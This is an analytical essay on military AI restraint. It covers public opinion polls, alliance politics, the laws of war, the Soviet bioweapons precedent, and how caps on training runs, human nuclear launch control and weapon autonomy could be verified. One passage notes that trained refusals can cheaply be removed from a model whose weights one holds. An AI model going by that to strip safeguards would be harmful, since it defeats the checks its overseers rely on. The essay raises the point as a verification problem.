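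Competition did not reduce support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A separate survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, found that 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a United Nations agency checking compliance. Many Americans seem to want reciprocal restraint but would abandon one-sided restraint if a rival went ahead, so a government that kept a ban on its own could lose public support when that happened.

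Public support for restraint also depends on how well autonomous weapons work. In the main experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans read about a commander choosing between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. They generally preferred the remote-controlled drone, but many switched if the autonomous drone had even a slightly lower risk of hitting the wrong target. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found in *Morally opposed?* that moral conviction was common but that some people's views depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Better technology could therefore weaken public support for a ban even without pressure from a rival.

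### What the Chinese public accepts

Autocrats face less pressure from voters, and the Chinese public does not seem to object strongly to military AI. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China. People in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

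In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including 1,000 in China, about six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from recommending evacuation routes to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The last had the least support in every country, but its average score fell below 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, only in Britain. The survey took place in January 2026.

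Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall support. Views varied far more among Americans and among Chinese respondents than between the two countries' averages. Some Chinese respondents may have hidden their doubts, which would make the real difference between countries harder to judge.

People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear AI because it is powerful, and so want their own army to have it. If so, warnings about AI's dangers could weaken support for restraint.

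### Whom Americans backed in the Anthropic dispute

The polls on Anthropic's refusal concerned a real limit. On 25 February 2026, two days before Hegseth's deadline, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF reported the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

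Morning Consult then surveyed 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants more limits. ARI's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the survey and gives the detailed answers. Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March and reported the results in *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

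| Question | For the limit or the company | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve lethal force by an AI system? (ARI) | 72% | 13% |
| May the government use AI to track Americans continuously? (ARI) | 62% | 24% |
| May AI companies restrict how their technology is used? (ITIF) | 53% | 29% |
| Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? (Change Research) | 47% | 31% |

Support was highest for the limits themselves and lower for a company's right to impose them, and it also varied with the wording of the question. In the ITIF poll, 67% agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government disagrees, but support fell to 53% when the alternative was to give the military full access for national security.

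Party loyalty made an even larger difference. In the ITIF poll, 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans wanted a person to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. But when Change Research asked people to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, Democrats chose Anthropic by 78% to 4% and Republicans chose Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Voters from military families favoured Anthropic by 44% to 35%.

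These opinions may not be firm, because more than half of the adults in the ITIF poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute. About half wanted the United States to keep its options open by researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and only 21% wanted to deploy them.

The polls don't show that consent makes a country more powerful, since they didn't measure whether limits on government make people more willing to enlist, pay higher taxes or accept a longer war. The lapse of Section 702 is better evidence that distrust can take a useful power away from a government, because members of Congress acted on that distrust.

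### When allies hold back intelligence

CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. American forces had begun destroying such boats that September, killing people on board. According to CNN's sources, British officials believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false, and the British government refused to discuss intelligence matters.

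The month before, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they shared with American agencies. Their reasons included possible human rights violations and the political use of intelligence.

If CNN's report is right, a close ally will withhold help from an operation it considers illegal. But the reported pause covered only one kind of intelligence, and the American strikes continued. The dispute was also about the legality of killing suspected smugglers, not about AI. A similar pause could do more damage in a war that depended on an ally's bases, satellites or radar.

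In February 2010 the European Parliament voted 378 to 196 to reject an agreement that gave the US Treasury access to European bank-transfer data for tracking terrorist funds. It approved a revised agreement in July, after negotiators added privacy safeguards. In this case, accepting limits restored the US government's access to useful intelligence.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much data the agency was collecting, including from allied countries. German media reported in 2015 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had cut back the internet surveillance it carried out for the NSA, because the NSA would not give reasons for each request. The two agencies reportedly resumed the work within months. Germany depended on American intelligence, and such dependence limits how far allies will go in protest.

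In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement that thousands of companies used to send personal data to the United States, largely because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Biden accepted new limits on surveillance in 2022, and the EU approved a replacement arrangement the next year. The limits brought a commercial benefit, though not an obvious military one. The EU relied partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to oversee those limits, but by 2026 the board had only one member.

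### Different rules inside NATO

NATO, the military alliance between the United States, Canada and 30 European countries, adopted six principles in 2021 for using AI. They include lawfulness, accountability and the ability to switch a system off if it behaves unexpectedly. Each member still decides what its own law requires, so forces in the same operation can be under different rules.

Suppose one country's radar finds a target, a second country's software recommends an attack, and a third country fires the missile. If the first country requires a person to check every target and the others do not, the alliance has three choices. It can apply the strictest rule to everyone, which slows the attack. It can leave out the first country's data and risk missing the target. Or its engineers can label the data so that the software requires a human check whenever the first country's rule applies.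 The third choice preserves the most capability, but the members have to agree on the labels and test them before a war.

NATO has dealt with such differences before, though not always well. In Afghanistan, many governments restricted where their troops could go or what they could do, and commanders complained that this made operations hard to plan. By contrast, the treaty banning cluster munitions explicitly lets its members fight alongside countries that still use them. Such differences seem easier to manage when governments agree in advance how to handle them.

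Shared software may reduce the problem. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven system for its military command in 2025, so European officers can now use software similar to their American counterparts'. The purchase also suggests that European governments do not consider AI-assisted targeting unacceptable in itself.

### Allies who want fewer limits

American restraint would worry some allies more than its absence would. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they fear a Russian attack. An American ban on autonomous weapons, or a ban broad enough to cover terminal guidance, could make these governments doubt that the United States would defend them effectively.

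Jungherr and colleagues found a similar tendency in public opinion. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Support among those with the least trust in Russia was only about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale than among those with the most.

Whether a limit wins allies depends on what it forbids. Limits on spying on Europeans have clearly helped American relations with Europe, but a limit on weapons that might stop a Russian invasion could hurt those relations, at least with the countries closest to Russia.

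### Will engineers do defence work?

A survey by Georgetown's CSET found that AI professionals had more mixed opinions about military work than the protest at Google over Project Maven had suggested two years earlier. Of 160 AI professionals at American companies, 38% felt positive about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense, 24% felt negative and the rest were neutral. The attractions included interesting problems and resources unavailable elsewhere, while the main worry was how the department would use their work.

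AI researchers object to some military and surveillance projects much more than others. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They found that 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine may have changed many minds since then.

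Some companies now advertise their military work as a service to democracy. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* describes such appeals from Helsing, a European maker of military AI, and from other new defence companies and investors. The essay criticises them and argues that governments should not weaken democratic safeguards to defend democracy. But it accepts that slow democratic decisions probably put autocracies ahead in the AI race.

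The 2026 dispute showed that many engineers still care about the terms of military work. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two exclusions, and OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Both companies still kept working with the department. If enough engineers had left to delay a military project, that would be strong evidence that dropping limits weakens a country, but no such delay is publicly known.

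A government can build autonomous weapons with the engineers who are willing. Engineers' refusals would matter more for the most advanced general models, because few people know how to build them and the same people serve civilian and military customers. An engineer who would gladly improve the department's logistics software may leave if an "any lawful use" clause in the company's contract also allows domestic surveillance. The department could then lose that engineer's help with logistics too.

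## The record of reciprocal and verifiable restraint

A limit stops being a handicap if the rival keeps it too. The rival has to accept the limit, and each side needs some way to detect cheating by the other. Governments have tried mutual limits on many older weapons and through rules of war, and the results suggest which limits on AI could bind both sides.

### How warring states have kept the laws of war

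In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), the draft of a later book, James Morrow studied twentieth-century wars between states. He scored each state's conduct towards each enemy on subjects such as prisoners of war, chemical weapons and the treatment of civilians. In the 947 cases with direct evidence, he found full compliance in 41%, high in 32%, low in 21% and frequent major violations in 6%.

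The two sides in a war tended to behave alike. Their scores matched in 54% of the comparisons and were more than one level apart in only 7%. The link remained when Morrow allowed for the intensity of the war, which could make both sides behave badly without either copying the other. After one side broke a rule, there was almost a five-in-six chance that its enemy would break the same rule within five days.

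Ratifying a treaty affected democracies and autocracies differently:

- Democracies that had ratified a treaty kept its rules better than democracies that had not. The latter had the worst record of any group, partly because democracies carried out most of the major bombing campaigns, which no treaty covered.
- Autocracies behaved much the same whether or not they had ratified. Morrow's earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), reports the same result.
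- When both sides had ratified, each reacted more strongly to the other's violations, by between 28% and 162% depending on the comparison. Democracies and autocracies did so about equally.

An autocracy's signature alone is therefore weak evidence of how the autocracy will behave. A treaty that both sides have ratified seems to work mainly by making retaliation more likely.

Some of Morrow's results support the objection to one-sided restraint. The two sides' combined record was worse when only the democracy had ratified than when only the autocracy had. Morrow's explanation is that the democracy was less willing to retaliate, so its enemy had less to fear. But there were few such cases, and only one of the differences was statistically significant.

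States also very rarely held back against an enemy that committed frequent major violations, and most of those that did had little means of retaliating. Morrow found only seven cases in which a state seems to have held back by choice, and all seven concerned the treatment of enemy wounded.

Compliance varied most with the subject of the rule. States had the best record on chemical and biological weapons and the worst on the treatment of civilians. Soldiers cannot use poison gas unless their commanders supply it, but any armed soldier can shoot a civilian. When so many people can break a rule, the enemy cannot easily tell a government's policy from one soldier's crime, and retaliation for the crime can start a feud. On the subjects that commanders control, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases if both had ratified the relevant treaty and in 37% if neither had.

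A ban on letting a machine launch nuclear weapons resembles the rules on gas, because only a country's top leaders could break it. A limit on autonomy in drones is more like the rules on prisoners if any unit in the field can break it by loading new software. AI limits are also harder to enforce through retaliation, because an army usually knows when its enemy has gassed its soldiers but may never learn that the enemy has secretly trained a model or changed a drone's software.

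Limits on domestic surveillance do not fit this pattern, because a democracy would gain nothing by surveilling its own citizens in response to China's surveillance of Chinese citizens.

### What did the United States lose by giving up biological weapons?

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. It destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but has no system of inspections.

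The Soviet Union did the opposite of what it had promised. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, concludes that between 1969 and 1971 Soviet leaders decided to build a new generation of biological weapons using genetic engineering. They hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but answered to the defence ministry. Zilinskas lists 15 agents that the programme turned into weapons, including smallpox, plague, the Marburg virus and four livestock diseases.

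The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 15 years, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, but Russian officials went back to denying it under Vladimir Putin.

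American restraint evidently did not persuade the Soviet Union to follow, partly because many Soviet officials did not believe it was real. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing, although Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this was false.

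The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American deception campaign of the late 1960s, which falsely implied that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. The campaign may have strengthened Soviet suspicions. An honest state can therefore need inspections as much as the state that suspects it, because it has no other good way to prove that it has ended its programme.

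The Soviet programme arose partly from distrust and partly because leading Soviet biologists wanted money for modern genetics and knew that military uses would attract it. It would probably have gone ahead even if the United States had kept its weapons, since the people running it were already telling their staff that the Americans had done so.

The United States lost whatever its own biological weapons would have done for it. The scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed had not seen the Soviet war plans, but they had heard ideas from military colleagues. One idea was to spread disease among Americans who had survived a nuclear war. American biological weapons would not have protected those survivors, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter the attack. Many of the scientists thought the main target was China.

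A better argument that giving up biological weapons was a real loss concerns a war with only limited use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union might have used biological weapons to sicken the crews of NATO airfields and ports. NATO would then have had to accept the damage, answer with conventional or chemical weapons, or risk a larger nuclear war. Biological weapons of its own would have given it another option. The United States already had a working capability, since Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the American programme had "finally reached fruition" when Nixon ended it.

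Even in that war, NATO's worst problem would have been its poor defences against disease. The United States could have prepared better without violating the treaty, which allowed vaccines, detectors and defensive research. But it did not know how much it needed to prepare, because the Soviet Union had kept its programme secret.

The loss was probably small, though nobody can measure it exactly because no such war happened. The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale for years and gained no known military or political advantage from it, and a secret weapon could not deter anyone. But the United States could tolerate the cheating because its nuclear weapons served much the same purpose as the weapons it had given up. Ukraine has no similar substitute for terminal guidance, so an army that gave up guided drones while its enemy secretly kept them would lose far more.

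### What governments have agreed on military AI

Governments have so far agreed on very little. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China both declined. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024.

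At the Spanish summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted.

The latest decision came in Geneva on 21 November 2026, at a conference of the 128 parties to the United Nations convention restricting certain conventional weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, while large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel did not. The conference promised further talks to develop rules within two years and left open whether the rules would be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) notes that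 the diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban.

| Agreement | Who accepted it | What it commits them to | How anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Chinese statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as a political promise | No method |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 countries, without the United States or China | Principles on human responsibility, testing and training, as a political promise | Countries may choose to share information |
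| Geneva decision, November 2026 | The parties to the convention, by consensus | More talks, with no limit on any weapon | Nothing to check yet |

None of these agreements legally prevents a government from fielding a weapon it wants. Only the 2024 statement sets a limit for both the United States and China, and each country has its own reasons to keep that limit. The statement is also a promise between two leaders, one of whom has left office. His successor has since replaced the American memorandum whose framework barred AI from the nuclear firing chain. Contacts between the two governments in 2026 do not appear to have produced a binding commitment on military AI or a way to verify the 2024 promise.

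The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the Geneva outcome more hopefully, as a path towards an international agreement. That is fair but incomplete, because the states that have the technology are the reluctant ones. A treaty without them would restrain its members but not the rivals that matter most.

### Checking a limit on large training runs

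Of the limits that rivals might agree on, a cap on the size of training runs is probably the easiest to check, because training the most powerful models takes so much equipment. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a system that builds on an international agreement that he and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on the largest amount of computing that anyone may use to train a model.
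2. They move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
3. They track new chips from the factory to those data centres. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so this is easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.
4. Monitoring equipment checks whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.
5. Governments restrict research that would let people build dangerous models with less computing, and they let rivals verify all of these steps.

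Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Each chip uses more than a kilowatt, including cooling, so 100,000 of them would draw over 100 megawatts. Satellites can see a data center of that size, and its electricity supply is hard to disguise.

A state could still hide smuggled chips, which leave no sales records, or put chips in military data centres that it refuses to open. It could also split one training run among many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and using intelligence agencies. If two states did not trust the monitoring at all, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but they would lose the chips' economic benefits.

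Better algorithms gradually weaken the whole system. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today. At the slowest rate, about 120 chips could train it in the same time four years from now. At the fastest rate, three chips would be enough after two years, and no inspector could find them. The proposal therefore restricts research as well as chips, although a secret government laboratory would be hard to rule out.

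Verifying restraint becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. A few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

A cap on training would slow the race to build more powerful AI. It would not restrict how a government uses the models it already has, so it could not replace a law on surveillance or a rule on weapons.

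### Checking that people control nuclear launch

Under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and check how many warheads a missile carried. Human control is harder to inspect because it is a procedure rather than an object that inspectors can count.

A government could invite observers to an exercise, show them which steps need a person, and explain what its computers do between the first warning of an attack and a launch. It would not let them examine the whole command network, because they might learn how to disable it. Barnett's methods would be little help, because software that recommends a launch could run on a few chips in a bunker.

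A government could also hide a second system. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which could pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to act before any missile could launch. The Western public learned about Perimeter only in the early 1990s.

Even with full access, inspectors might miss the more likely danger, that a leader will rely on an AI warning without being able to check it. If an AI system reported incoming missiles and a president had six minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but might have no independent information and no time to look for any. Rivals could reduce this danger by telling each other how they use AI in their warning systems and by requiring a second source of evidence, though neither could fully check the other.

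The 2024 promise may hold without inspections, mainly because both sides would have kept this limit anyway. Leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves, and an accidental launch would be so harmful that the limit makes sense even if the rival drops it.

### Checking autonomy in a weapon

An inspector who opens a strike drone will find a camera, a chip and probably a radio. A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has chosen needs these parts, and so does one that can select a vehicle automatically. The difference is mostly in the software, and the army could show the inspector a compliant version and load another after the inspection.

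*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out a similar problem with language models. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply remove the refusals its developer trained into it. A state would therefore have to show what a model was like when it was inspected and that it had not changed since. The state would also have to show that it had no other, secret models.

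One proposed answer is to build the limit into the chip, so that it runs only approved software and can prove to an inspector which version it is running. Patell and Guest discuss a flexible form of this idea for AI chips in general, but cite an estimate that it may take several more years to develop. Built-in limits would suit large data centres better than cheap drones, whose makers could use a different chip. Armies also update their software often, and would hate to wait for a rival's approval each time.

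Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested another method in 2013. Each time a weapon fired, the army would store a record of what the operator saw and ordered, calculate a short code from it, and give only the code to an international body. If someone later questioned the attack, the army would have to produce the record. Any change to the record would change the code, so the army could not alter it undetected. The details would stay secret unless there was a dispute. But an army could still fake a record before calculating the code, or leave its secret weapons out of the system.

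In a war, each side can also study the wreckage of the other's drones. This may reveal which chips and software the drones used, but only after the attack and only if enough of the wreckage survives.

A treaty could avoid the software problem by limiting features that inspectors could measure and an army cannot change quickly, such as how much explosive a small drone may carry or how long it can stay in the air. Such limits would also ban many remotely piloted drones, so Ukraine and the countries near Russia would be unlikely to accept them. For now, a state that agreed to limit autonomy in its weapons would mostly have to trust its rival. During combat, either side might mistake a malfunction or one unit's homemade software update for a deliberate breach.

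### Could a leading state promise not to crush its rivals?

Patell and Guest study a different kind of restraint. They imagine that the United States is about to build AI that would let it destroy any rival's independence at little risk to itself, which they call "trampling" the rival. A rival that fears being trampled could attack first, even if AI never makes trampling possible, so the United States would benefit from convincing rivals that it would not trample them.

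A government could sincerely promise to leave China alone and still use the same AI against its own citizens, so such a promise has little to do with limits on surveillance or policing at home. It also does not require the leading state to slow down or give up its lead.

Talk is cheap, so the promise needs something to back it up. Patell and Guest take four kinds of *costly signal* from research on international relations:

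| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public promise that puts its reputation at risk | A dominant state may no longer care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money to prepare for a crisis | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay it too |
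| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps the promise | Assets that a third party holds | The sum may have to be enormous |

Suppose an aggressive government values crushing its rivals at 100 and would lose 30 in reputation by breaking a promise of restraint. It would still gain 70 by breaking the promise, so its rivals have no reason to believe it. Giving up another 40 in advance to look peaceful would not help, because that loss is the same whether or not the government keeps its word. Breaking the promise would stop being worthwhile only if the penalty for doing so were more than 100.

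Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the *power shift problem*. A penalty that seems huge today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The *type shift problem* is that the government may change. An election can bring in a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more aggressive as total dominance comes within reach. A new leader can quickly abandon even an admission of fact, as happened when Russia reversed its position on the Soviet biological weapons programme.

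A state could try to make betrayal impossible rather than just discourage it, for instance by building AI that refuses to help violate another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. It would need refusals that nobody could remove and that every later model inherited, which developers do not know how to build. It could also be dangerous, because a technique for making an AI's behaviour permanent could make bad behaviour permanent too.

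A weaker version would write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how American models should behave. Officials could get around this provision, but removing it would at least serve as a warning. The Department of War has instead demanded models without usage constraints, which a Chinese planner could reasonably read as a sign that the United States wants to keep every option open.

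Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a realistic case, in which the rival is unsure about everything. Suppose China would attack if it saw more than a 20% chance of being crushed. It thinks there is a 60% chance that such a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it. Multiplied together, these give a 21% chance of being crushed, so China would attack. If diplomacy and a few costly signals cut the last figure to 40%, the total would fall to about 17%, and China would hold back. Imperfect reassurance could therefore prevent a war, although nobody knows the real numbers.

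### Is the chance to agree on restraint disappearing?

In August 2026, Barnett argued that governments could soon lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, even if they all came to want to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. His paper lists 15 ways in which the option could disappear and judges how easily governments could undo each one:

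- **Reversible (4).** States refuse to let inspectors in, for example, or AI companies gain too much political influence.
- **Difficult to reverse (6).** Chips spread to many unknown places, or people learn to train large models across small sites.
- **Almost impossible to reverse (5).** Someone discovers a much more efficient way to train AI, or releases a model that can cause a catastrophe.

Nobody can tell in advance when the last chance to halt will pass, so Barnett thinks governments should start early. He believes that measures to keep that option open would be fairly cheap today, while most of the world's AI computing power is still in a few large data centres. These measures would not commit anyone to a halt.

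The argument is convincing about chips and algorithms, because knowledge that has spread cannot be taken back. It is less clear that early action would stay easy. Governments would have to track a valuable industry for years and eventually restrict research, and the United States and China would have to let each other inspect sites they now keep secret. Barnett acknowledges that a government expecting such an agreement might also stockpile chips beforehand.

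Barnett concedes that a state that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind, so he argues that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. If the means of verification disappear, a country that wants to slow development will have to do so alone or not at all.

His deadline applies to limits on building AI. A legislature can restrict domestic surveillance without knowing where China's chips are, even after the technology has spread. But it may face a different deadline, because a government that already uses AI to watch its opponents could prevent them from winning the election they would need to change the law.
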